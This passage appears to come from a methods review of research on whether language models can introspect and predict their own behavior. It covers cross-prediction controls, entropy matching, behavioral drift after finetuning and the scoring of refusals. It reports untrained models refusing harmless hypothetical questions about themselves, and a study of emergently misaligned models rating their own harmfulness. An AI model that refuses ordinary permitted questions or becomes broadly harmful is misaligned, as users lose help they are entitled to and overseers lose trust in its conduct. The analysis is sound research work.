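Researchers could check for this by comparing M2's wrong predictions with M2's own behavior. If they match more often than chance would explain, M2 is describing itself. Naming the target in each question might also help, although the models in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment still made predictions that resembled their own behavior when the target was named.

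### Controlling for similarity

A second model's own habits distort its predictions less when it behaves like the target model, so Llama's and GPT-4o's advantage in predicting their own behavior could also reflect each model's perfect similarity to itself. The regression in Song and colleagues' grammar study of 21 open models shows how to control for this similarity.

They compared each model's direct preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, with the preference it gave when asked. The direct preference is the difference in log probability:

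D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They measured the prompted preference by comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option. They used eight wordings and analyzed 294 sentence pairs, leaving out pairs on which nearly all the models agreed.

The fit between models A and B is the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences. The regression separates the effect of similarity from any same-model effect:

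fit(A, B) = α + β × similarity(A, B) + γ × same(A, B)

Here same(A, B) is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. β measures how much the fit improves with similarity, and γ is the extra fit when a model is paired with itself. Suppose the fit rises linearly from 0.20 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.36 at a similarity of 0.9. The trend then predicts a fit of 0.40 at a similarity of 1. A model whose fit with itself is 0.41 has almost no same-model effect (γ = 0.01), while a model whose fit with itself is 0.55 has an effect of 0.15.

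The estimate depends on the trend near a similarity of 1, which the near-identical OLMo models help establish. Without near-identical models, researchers have to extrapolate from much less similar pairs and assume that the trend stays linear.

Song and colleagues measured similarity both by correlating two models' direct preferences and by sorting pairs according to how closely the models are related. They found no evidence of a same-model effect with either measure. A model's fit with itself differed significantly from its fit with unrelated models, but not from its fit with near-twins, versions with different amounts of assistant training, or other members of its family.

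This null result is compatible with the advantage Binder and colleagues found, because these models were not trained to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counts self-prediction among the abilities suggestive of introspection, but it does not treat earlier behavioral results as decisive and notes that most earlier studies did not examine the models' internal activity.

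*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model has an advantage in interpreting itself "under appropriate elicitation". This wording allows for an advantage that appears only after training. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on poor elicitation. Training a model to predict itself is a serious attempt at elicitation, so failures after such training are stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

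The similarity objection still applies when the second model is trained on the first model's behavior. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies, and the original cross-prediction experiment included no pairs of nearly identical models. It therefore did not measure how well a model can predict a very similar one.

### Relatives as outsiders

Guo and colleagues tested a much closer outsider. After training a Qwen3-8B model, they took a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B and trained it on the first model's behavior and explanations. The copy correctly predicted how removing the hint would affect the first model's answer in 78.5% of cases, while the first model itself was right in about 88%.

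This is stronger evidence for a self-specific advantage than a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o is. But the copy's predictions also fit its own behavior better than they fit the target's, so the copy's own habits probably caused some of its errors here too. The size of the advantage over a neutral observer is still unknown.

Related models did better in a different kind of test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a certain kind of text, such as city names. They took each feature from Llama-3.1-8B and inserted it directly into the model that had to describe it. Another AI model rated how closely each description matched an existing label. The ratings are converted here to a scale of 100.

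| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B's features | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without prior alignment | 63.9 |

The two closest relatives did as well as the model itself. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-trained relative scored 57.1 and Gemma itself scored 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that a model and its variants best explain the model's features, and that similar activations improve performance. If the model had been compared only with Qwen, its advantage would have looked like privileged access, although its relatives had the same advantage.

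The comparison shows how much the choice of outsider matters, but it is only partly relevant to predicting behavior. The explainer in this test receives numbers from inside the target, so it benefits from encoding information the same way the target does, whereas an outsider that predicts behavior receives only text.

### Opposite results with the same pair of models

Li and colleagues also tested hint removal, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as both targets and outsiders. To count as correct, a prediction must state both whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and which letter the target would then give. The paper appeared in November 2025 and was revised in 2026, and later work cites it under either year.

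| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 7.1 |

The average lead is about 16 points, close to the 15 points for Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Without training, both models predicted themselves with under 9% accuracy. The question asks how "the assistant" would answer, so the second model does not have to interpret "you" as referring to another model.

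Li and colleagues also keep the prediction target fixed by finetuning a copy of each model and scoring the copy's predictions against the original's behavior. So strictly speaking, the copy is predicting the original model's behavior, not its own.

The two targets saw different hints. Qwen's prompts stated "The answer is B", while Llama's gave B as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. The researchers chose these wordings so that each target would change its answer on a reasonable share of questions. Both predictors saw the same hint for a given target, so the wording does not create the lead for either target. But it could help explain why Qwen's lead is so much larger than Llama's. Any estimate of the difference in skill between the two models is therefore rough.

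*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported a cross-prediction test with nearly the same pair of models, except that it used the instruction-trained version of Llama. It found no self-advantage for either target.

Their prompts come mostly from real conversations with users. For each prompt, they sample a model's responses, look for an unexpected behavior, and have an AI agent edit the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and misstated the range of the code's random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

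The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that an edit would change the behavior. They labeled the claim true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, labeled it false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out the cases in between. They then trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" to such claims about their own responses.

The training generalized to new investigations, to prompts from an automated testing tool, and to hint questions that were not part of the training. For example, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether a user's opinion had determined its verdict on a moral dispute. The reported error rates imply that its accuracy rose from 50% before training to roughly 87% afterwards. On exam questions with hints, accuracy rose from 50% to roughly 65%.

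Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen and Llama on the same 23,944 examples of each target model's behavior. On more than 1,300 new claims about each target, the other model did as well as the target itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model with no training on the targets' behavior, also did about as well on the new investigations. So a model can generalize widely and improve greatly on its untrained version without privileged access.

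### Why the results may differ

Karvonen and colleagues say they are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, and they suggest two possible explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing with only some models and tasks. Alternatively, their broader task may need more data. The second explanation assumes that a model must learn in general how the target reacts to edits before it can learn to use information about itself, and that this first step is quick in a narrow task with one kind of hint.

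If the second explanation is right, a self-advantage should appear as the training set grows, which researchers could test. The feature-description results are some evidence against it, because there the advantage was largest with little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. But these results don't settle the question, because describing a feature is very different from judging an edit.

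The studies also differ in what the outsider sees. Karvonen and colleagues show both predictors the target's response before asking about an edit. In the Gemma example, an outsider can read the mistaken explanation and see that it follows from the parameter names. In the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, the predictors see the question and the hint but not the target's answer. The target can draw on its own tendency to choose a particular letter, while the outsider has to infer that tendency.

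The kind of answer being predicted may also matter. An outsider can partly predict whether a model would change its answer by judging how difficult the question is, but it is harder to guess which wrong letter the model would choose. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its lead was 7.5 points for naming the right letter but only 2.9 points on a score for whether the answer would change. Qwen's leads were 19 and 16.5 points, so the explanation is incomplete.

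Finally, self-simulation should be easiest when the behavior is short. Models show the clearest advantage in predicting themselves when the behavior is a word, character or letter they would produce immediately. Karvonen and colleagues ask how an edit would affect the frequency of a behavior across many long responses. A single forward pass doesn't produce that frequency, or a model's overall rate of sycophancy. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the two models and the amount of training fixed while varying the length of the behavior and whether the predictors see the target's response.

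### When privileged access is impossible or unnecessary

Some tests require information that a model is very unlikely to have. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had two GPT and two Gemini models write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than chance.

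The temperature example is a useful warning about plausible self-reports but weak evidence about self-prediction. Temperature affects the choice of each word after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has no direct internal record of the setting and can only infer it from the text, as an outsider can. But the computation that leads to a model's answer takes place inside the network.

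Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, in which a process counts only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, this is not introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

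They accept the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access in finetuned models. But their definition, applied literally to behavior, would be much harder to meet. A third party who can use the model can run the short prompt and read the second character of the answer. This takes little compute and is almost always right, while the model's own prediction is right about half the time. Beating M2 therefore shows an advantage only over observers who have a behavioral record but can't run the model.

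### Looking inside the model

Cross-prediction compares only answers, so it cannot show how a model arrives at a correct prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* requires more than accuracy for introspection. A model's report must also depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model, so inferring the state from the model's own earlier text does not count. The model must also represent that it is in that state, not just put the state into words.

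Guo and colleagues tested the causal part of this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They paired questions that had the same hint but led to different behavior, copied activations between them at different layers and positions, and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its prediction about removing the hint. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so patches that changed the answer also tended to change the prediction.

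Some correlation is unavoidable because the answering and predicting runs begin with the same question, and copying part of the question's processing can affect anything that follows. For comparison, a second model was trained without the penalty that keeps behavior stable. Its predictions fit its original behavior better than its current behavior, and its correlation was only 0.53. The first model's higher correlation therefore suggests that answering and predicting share more of the same computation in that model. It does not show that the model represents its own state as its own, and the researchers consider their account of the mechanism incomplete.

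## Answer entropy and training that changes the behavior

Training a model to predict itself can also change the answers it has to predict. If its new answers are more uniform, or more like those of other models, its predictions can become more accurate even though it has learned nothing about itself.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 50 of 100 prompts and "no" to the rest. After training, it answers "yes" to 90 and "no" to 10. Always guessing "yes" would predict its answers with 50% accuracy before training and 90% afterwards, so prediction accuracy can rise with no gain in self-knowledge.

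Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. If the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Answer entropy is 1 bit when a model splits evenly between two answers, 0.47 bits when it splits 90/10, and 0 bits when it always gives the same answer.

The majority-answer baseline depends only on how often the most common answer occurs, whereas entropy depends on the frequencies of all the answers. Suppose a model's second character is "a" half the time. If it is "e" the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If ten other letters share the other half equally, the entropy is 2.66 bits. The baseline is 50% in both cases, but a predictor that can tell when the answer isn't "a" will always be right in the first case, while in the second it must still choose among ten letters whenever the answer isn't "a".

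Entropy can describe the spread of answers across prompts or the spread of repeated answers to a single prompt. A model that always says "yes" to half the prompts and always says "no" to the other half has 1 bit of entropy across prompts and none within them, so a perfect predictor could be right every time. If the model instead flips a coin on every prompt, it still has 1 bit across prompts but also has 1 bit within each prompt, and no predictor can expect to be right more than half the time. The entropy across prompts minus the average entropy within them is how much information the prompts carry about the answers. When training moves a consistent model from a 50/50 split of answers across prompts to 90/10, this amount falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so a predictor has less to gain from seeing the prompt.

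Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowers the entropy of a model's output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that the drop is concentrated in text the model writes as the assistant and is larger when the model reads its own earlier output. Researchers correcting for this drop should therefore measure it on the test prompts themselves.

### Matching the test sets

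One correction is to select test prompts so that the answers are as varied after training as before. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and training raises the number of "yes" answers from 500 to 900. The researchers keep all 100 prompts that now get a "no" and a random 100 of those that get a "yes". Always guessing "yes" is then right only half the time, as it was before training.

If the trained model correctly predicts 95% of its "yes" answers and 30% of its "no" answers, its accuracy is 88.5% on all 1,000 prompts but 62.5% on the matched set. If it also scored 62.5% before training, the apparent gain of 26 points came entirely from the change in behavior. Matching discards 800 prompts, and the result depends somewhat on which "yes" prompts remain.

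Binder and colleagues use this method to check whether training just made their models more predictable, and they report that their results hold. They write in the text that they matched the entropy, but in the chart's caption that they matched the majority-answer baseline. These are equivalent when a question has two possible answers, but they can differ considerably when the answer is a character or a word. A model that gives four answers 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time has an entropy of about 1 bit, the same as an even split between two answers, but its baseline is 80% instead of 50%.

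The chart also covers only GPT-4o, in an experiment that deliberately changed its behavior. It gives no matched figure for the rise in GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% after self-prediction training. The cross-prediction results need this correction less. Llama and GPT-4o both predict the same answers from the trained Llama, so more uniform answers make the task easier for both.

### Changing a model's behavior on purpose

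In that experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, such as lists of countries to continue. These examples contained no hypothetical questions. The finetuning changed GPT-4o's behavior on some held-out prompts, and the researchers asked it hypothetical questions about those prompts. If it had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior, its predictions should fit its old answers better than its new ones.

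They fit the new answers better, with an accuracy of 35.4% compared with 21.7% for the old ones. The conference poster by Binder and colleagues gives the results for five properties:

| Property | Matches old behavior | Matches new behavior |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Fits a described attitude | 24.0% | 76.0% |
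| Among the named options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Average of properties | 21.7% | 35.4% |

The five rows average 48.9% for the new behavior, so the overall figure of 35.4% must include harder properties or give the harder ones more weight. The effect was similar in GPT-4 but only weak in GPT-3.5.

The test uses only prompts where the behavior changed, so a prediction can't match both the old and the new answer. On average, 43% of predictions matched neither. On questions with two possible answers, every prediction must match one or the other, so those rows add up to 100%. Random guessing would match each answer 50% of the time, so the 76% for attitudes is only 26 points above chance, although it is 52 points above the 24% for the old behavior.

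A change in the model's usual answer could also produce this pattern. Suppose GPT-4o made the wealth-seeking choice in 80 of 100 dilemmas before finetuning and in 20 afterwards, with 60 choices changing from wealth-seeking to cautious. If the model now predicted "cautious" every time, its predictions would match its new behavior in all 60 changed cases and its old behavior in none. The entropy and the baseline are the same before and after, so matching the test sets would not reveal the problem. Separating the changed prompts by the direction of the change would be a better check, because a model that can tell how it will respond to each prompt should score above 50% in both groups.

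Binder and colleagues describe this evidence for introspection as indirect. They argue that another model finetuned on the same answers is unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. Testing this directly would require a second model that learns to predict GPT-4o's original behavior, is finetuned on the same Claude answers, and then predicts GPT-4o's changed behavior.

Models began to lose the ability to predict their own behavior when trained on more than 1,000 Claude answers. In early tests, adding self-prediction examples to the training data seemed to reduce this loss, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

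Guo and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in a later experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a hint would affect its answers to exam questions, while also teaching it answers to multiple-choice questions full of invented words. Although no training example asked it to predict its behavior on the invented questions, it did so correctly in 90.5% of cases. A version with the same prediction training but without the invented questions predicted this new behavior only at chance. The ability to report behavior therefore extended to newly learned answers, but those answers were in the training data, so an outside model with the same data might have predicted them as well.

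*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar change in how models describe themselves in general. Models rated themselves as more harmful after finetuning that made them broadly harmful, and the ratings moved back after further training made the models safer. The effect was strong in models finetuned on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those finetuned on code. A model that has become more harmful might rate any AI system as more harmful, so it would be useful to also ask it about AI agents in general.

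### Scoring the whole distribution

Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers with how often it gives them. Binder and colleagues do this with the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap across bins described earlier. A lower MAD is better.

Binning by the actual probabilities makes the test harder to pass by guessing. A predictor that gives "a" the same probability for every prompt cannot match both the prompts where "a" is nearly certain and those where it is rare. But errors can cancel out within a bin. If two answers each have a probability of 70% and the model predicts 95% for one and 45% for the other, the predictions average 70% and the bin shows no error.

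The scores given earlier for second characters were 23.0 percentage points for the untrained Llama 70B, 8.7 after self-prediction training and 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Llama and GPT-4o also predicted the probabilities of their second and third most likely answers well, although their training labels identified only the most likely one.

GPT-4o's self-prediction advantage held for all four properties that the researchers checked, whereas Llama's was clear for only two of them.

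Changes in entropy can affect MAD. If a model answers "yes" half the time and predicts "yes" with 100% probability, its predictions for both answers are off by 50 points. If training makes it answer "yes" 90% of the time, the same predictions are off by only 10 points. If training made Llama's answers less varied, this could explain part of its improvement from 23.0 to 8.7.

Comparing self-prediction with cross-prediction avoids this problem only if both predictors have the same target. According to the caption of the main calibration chart, Llama predicts GPT-4o in the cross-trained condition, and vice versa. If the 21.3 is for Llama predicting GPT-4o, the gap between 21.3 and 8.7 may partly reflect a difference in how varied the two models' answers are. Reporting the MAD of a fixed set of predictions for each target would help separate this effect from any advantage of self-prediction.

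### Measuring the behavior again

The labels for self-prediction training describe the model as it was before the training. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 of 100 questions, and researchers train it to say "60" when asked how many. If the training also changes its behavior so that it now answers "yes" to 75, its report is 15 too low even though it learned what they taught it. Researchers who compare the report with the original labels will count it as perfect, so they need to measure the behavior again after training.

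Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They focused on the models' tendency to say "yes", using questions in 151 categories unrelated to their nine main evaluations. In each category, "yes" expresses the category's behavior in some questions and "no" expresses it in others. If a model expresses the behavior in 70% of the first group and 45% of the second, its acquiescence gap is 25 percentage points. The researchers chose this gap because it differs much more between models than the overall rates of agreement do, so knowing how other models behave helps little in predicting it.

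The researchers trained each model by showing it several questions of one kind and asking how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The label was the model's measured rate of "yes" answers. They then tested the models on 40 held-out categories and compared the predicted gaps with both the original behavior and the behavior after training.

In the table, drift is the size of the change in the acquiescence gap, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The other figures are correlations, with a noise ceiling of about 0.98. The Qwen model here is Qwen2.5-72B, while the single-prompt experiment used the smaller Qwen3-30B.

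| Model | Drift | Untrained model and its behavior | Trained model and its new behavior | Trained model and its old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

After training, all four models predicted their new behavior better than the untrained models predicted theirs, so the improvement holds when behavior is re-measured. The choice of target matters most for the models that changed most. The two correlations after training differ by 0.20 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen, but by about 0.01 for Gemma and DeepSeek. DeepSeek changed the least but had the lowest correlation with its new behavior, so low drift does not guarantee good predictions.

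Qwen is the clearest example of a model that learned to predict its behavior from before the training. Its predictions correlate at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior, so scoring them against the original labels would overstate how well it predicts its current behavior. Blandfort and Pawar instead say that Llama partly describes its old behavior, but in their table its predictions correlate better with its new behavior. They also measured Llama's new behavior on a smaller sample of 100 items, which should lower that correlation. Either their description of Llama is wrong or its two figures are swapped.

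In principle, researchers could repeat the process by measuring the trained model, training a fresh copy of the original on the new measurements, and continuing until the behavior stopped changing. The labels would then describe the model trained on them, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed point. The table covers only one round, and further rounds are not guaranteed to reach a fixed point.

### Keeping the behavior stable

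Another option is to limit the drift during training. Guo and colleagues do this with the penalty mentioned earlier, which they add to the usual training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

Training minimizes the total loss. The prediction loss is high when the model gives the wrong answer about its behavior, and the KL penalty grows as its ordinary answers move away from the original ones. A larger weight λ penalizes these changes more. In the hint experiment, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original ones on about 86% of training examples when training included the KL penalty, compared with 54% when it did not.

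The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it, and where behavior did change, the predictions mostly matched the new behavior. Guo and colleagues found that when the old and new behavior required different predictions, the trained model's prediction fit the new behavior in 79% of cases for hints on exam questions, 82% for judgments of people's conduct in Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals. This happened even though all the labels it was trained on described the old behavior. Without the penalty, the predictions fit the old behavior better overall.

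They also checked whether the new behavior was just easier to predict. The answers had not collapsed into one category, and the model was good at recognizing both when removing the hint would change its answer and when it would not. The fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained as an outsider was right about the trained model 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's accuracy on the original behavior, so the new behavior was no easier for an outsider to learn.

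The reason the predictions follow the new behavior is less clear. In one test, the researchers replaced the labels at every training step so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behavior. The predictions followed the current behavior when at least 70% of the labels matched, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or less. This suggests that the labels must stay roughly correct as the model changes. But higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, caused much more drift and made the predictions favor the new behavior more strongly. Guo and colleagues count this as evidence against their explanation.

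The training method matters too. LoRA is a form of finetuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Its rank determines the add-on's size. In the hint experiment, predictions favored the new behavior only at ranks of 96 and above. Binder and colleagues trained Llama with a rank of 32, and Blandfort and Pawar also used LoRA, so their models' predictions may not follow changes in behavior the way those of fully finetuned models do. The tasks differ enough that this needs testing.

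### Subtracting the gain in typicality

Measuring the behavior again after training ensures that the predictions are compared with the trained model, but it doesn't show whether that model has become easier to predict. For rates of behavior, the main concern is that the model becomes more like other models, because a general idea of how AI assistants behave would then describe it more accurately. Uniform answers are less of a concern, since identical rates leave no ranking to predict.

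Blandfort and Pawar therefore check how much better the cross-model mean, the average of other models' measured rates, predicts the trained model than the original one. The other models have not changed and the method never consults the model itself, so any improvement must come from the change in its behavior. They subtract this improvement from the improvement in the model's self-report:

self-specific gain = change in self-report correlation − change in cross-model mean correlation

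On DiscrimEval, which measures how decisions differ between demographic groups, Llama's self-report correlation rose by 0.218 after training on its own rates. The correlation for the cross-model mean also rose, by 0.126, so less than half of the improvement (0.092) is self-specific.

The table shows the results for all four models, along with a variant of the training that uses deviations from other models.

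| Model and training labels | Change in self-report | Change in cross-model mean | Self-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, own rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma, own rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen, own rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek, own rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Llama, deviations | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
| Gemma, deviations | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
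| DeepSeek, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

The figures for Llama and Qwen are shaky. Blandfort and Pawar leave both models out of the DiscrimEval results in their full comparison before and after training because the behavior is too noisy to score. The figures for Gemma and DeepSeek are more reliable. Gemma has by far the largest gain, but only on DiscrimEval. After Gemma was trained on its own rates, its self-report correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 on sycophancy and from 0.23 to 0.20 on Capability.

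Blandfort and Pawar also applied this control to Llama after the single-prompt training modeled on the work of Binder and colleagues. They report that the self-specific gain was essentially zero but do not give the figures. This result covers only Llama's self-reported rates on DiscrimEval, and they attribute all of the improvement in those rates to more predictable behavior. The rise in Llama's accuracy on single prompts, from 45.8% to 73.6%, involves a different kind of prediction, and the relevant check is a majority-answer baseline computed from the trained model's answers.

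### Training on what makes a model different

In the variant, the labels measure only how a model's behavior differs from that of other models. The question asks how many more or fewer times this model would answer "yes" than a typical language model would. If the model answers "yes" to 46 of 100 questions and the other models average 63, the label is −17. A model can't reduce its errors on such labels just by learning how assistants usually behave.

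The training teaches models something about how they differ from others, but where it helps depends on the model. On DiscrimEval, Gemma's self-specific gain rose from 0.289 to 0.403 with the new labels, and Llama's barely changed. DeepSeek's fell from 0.135 to −0.042, although it had a self-specific gain of about 0.15 on sycophancy. On the acquiescence gap, which is much closer to the training task, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps after re-measurement rose from 0.47 to 0.84 for Llama and from −0.12 to 0.58 for DeepSeek.

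### When subtraction fails

Subtraction assumes, usually wrongly, that a change in typicality affects the self-report and the cross-model mean equally. If a model's self-report contains only general knowledge about AI assistants, its correlation with the model's behavior is g × r, where g is the self-report's correlation with the cross-model mean and r is the cross-model mean's correlation with the behavior.

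If training raises r from 0.4 to 0.6 and g is 0.5, the self-report's correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Subtracting the full rise of 0.2 in the cross-model mean leaves an apparent gain of −0.1, even though the model's self-knowledge hasn't changed. Subtraction therefore removes too much when behavior becomes more typical. If g is between 0 and 1 and training does not change it, Llama's true gain on DiscrimEval would lie between 0.092 and 0.218.

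When training makes behavior less typical, the error goes in the other direction. Blandfort and Pawar report that after Llama was trained on deviations, the correlation for the cross-model mean fell from 0.70 to 0.53, and that this large drift makes the subtraction uninterpretable. These figures probably refer to sycophancy, since the correlation rose on DiscrimEval. With g at 0.5, the correlation for a purely generic self-report would fall by 0.085. Subtracting the cross-model mean's change of −0.17 would then produce an apparent self-specific gain of 0.085. DeepSeek's gain of 0.135 on DiscrimEval has the same weakness, because its self-report improved by only 0.040 and the other 0.095 comes from the fall in the cross-model mean.

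Training can also improve a model's general knowledge of AI assistants, which would raise g. If r stays at 0.5 and g rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the self-report's correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The cross-model mean predicts no better than before, so subtracting it makes the entire improvement look self-specific. This could explain part of Gemma's gain after training on its own rates.

The partial correlation between self-report and behavior, controlling for the cross-model mean, would handle all three cases better. It is zero in each case before and after training, as it should be when a self-report contains only general knowledge. Researchers would have to compute it from the re-measured behavior, and they would still need enough trials to keep noise in the measured rates from hiding a small effect.

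## Wording, answer format and refusals

A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly, so its score can rise sharply once it starts answering. Wording has similar effects because it influences whether a model gives an estimate, states a principle or declines to choose.

### When a model does not answer

Binder and colleagues found that untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for example by replying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. Other answers broke the required format, for instance by giving a whole word when the question asked for one character. The past-tense wording of the full prompts may have encouraged refusals, because nobody had asked the model anything earlier in the conversation.

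The researchers counted all such responses as wrong, so the reported accuracy is a product:

accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on the answered questions

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 50 right. It is right 60% of the time when it answers, but its reported accuracy is 30% if refusals count as wrong. If training only teaches it to answer, and it does equally well on the questions it used to refuse, its reported accuracy doubles to 60% with no gain in self-knowledge.

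Refusals by the untrained models could explain much of the improvement after self-prediction training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. If the trained model answered every question, the whole gain would disappear if the untrained model had failed to answer 34% of them. The corresponding figures are 46% for Llama 3.1 70B and 56% for GPT-3.5, close to the overall refusal rate of about half. The effect must vary between properties, however, because untrained GPT-4o was right on 77.5% of the questions about named options, so it failed to answer at most 22.5% of them.

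Refusals are much less likely to distort the comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction, because trained models nearly always comply. Binder and colleagues say that their rules about refusals therefore don't affect most of their main results. That is true of comparisons between trained models, but not of those between a model before and after training.

Leaving refusals out usually creates the opposite bias, making the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model answers the 40 questions it finds easy and gets 36 right, but refuses another 60, of which it would have got 24 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the refusals are left out, but it would have been 60% if the model had answered everything. Binder and colleagues worried that a model might instead refuse when it was certain of its behavior, in which case leaving out refusals would make it look worse than it is. They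 did not observe this.

Researchers should therefore report the share of questions answered, the accuracy on those questions, and the overall accuracy with refusals counted as wrong. In the first example, these are 50%, 60% and 30%. A reader can then work out that the model's accuracy without refusals would have been between 30% and 80%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right. To compare a model before and after training, researchers could also score both versions on the questions both answered and calculate a majority-answer baseline for that subset.

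Binder and colleagues drop object-level prompts that a model refuses, because no prediction about the second character of a refusal could count as correct. Their test therefore covers only prompts that the model answers as instructed.

### Predicting a refusal

Refusal can also be the behavior a model has to predict. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation.

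Gondil separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its tendency to predict refusal. The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model predicted a refusal, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it did so. Signal detection theory combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

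The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means the model is biased toward predicting refusal.

Suppose two models each refuse 100 of 200 requests. The first predicts refusal for 84 of the requests it refuses and 16 of those it answers, which gives a d′ of about 2, a c of 0 and an accuracy of 84%. The second predicts refusal for 98 of the requests it refuses and 50 of those it answers. Its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about −1 and its accuracy is 74%.

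Llama 3.1 405B had a similar problem. Its d′ of 3.29 was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 95.7% for Sonnet. It predicted its behavior correctly for 98.9% of the requests it nearly always refuses, but for only 68.7% of those it nearly always answers.

The definition of refusal matters even more. Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals, in which a model declines a request but offers something related, as refusals. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changes, from 80.0% to 79.7%, because it rarely refuses partially. Their ranking reverses even though their predictions and behavior are the same. Gondil's question, as described, is only whether the model will refuse, so a model could predict its response perfectly and still be marked wrong.

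Gondil also finds that counting only predictions with the highest confidence rating raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy to 98.3%, keeping 85.4% of its predictions, but lowers Llama's accuracy to 76.3%. Gondil did not have other models predict these refusals, so the high scores could reflect general knowledge of what AI assistants refuse.

### Asking about "you" or about AI agents

In the generic-subject control, the questions about "you" and about AI agents originally differed in more than their subject. The generic version had an extra introduction and asked about "100 capable AI agents", which might lead to more graded estimates. Its description of the situation also still addressed the model as "you", so a model might have imagined itself in both cases.

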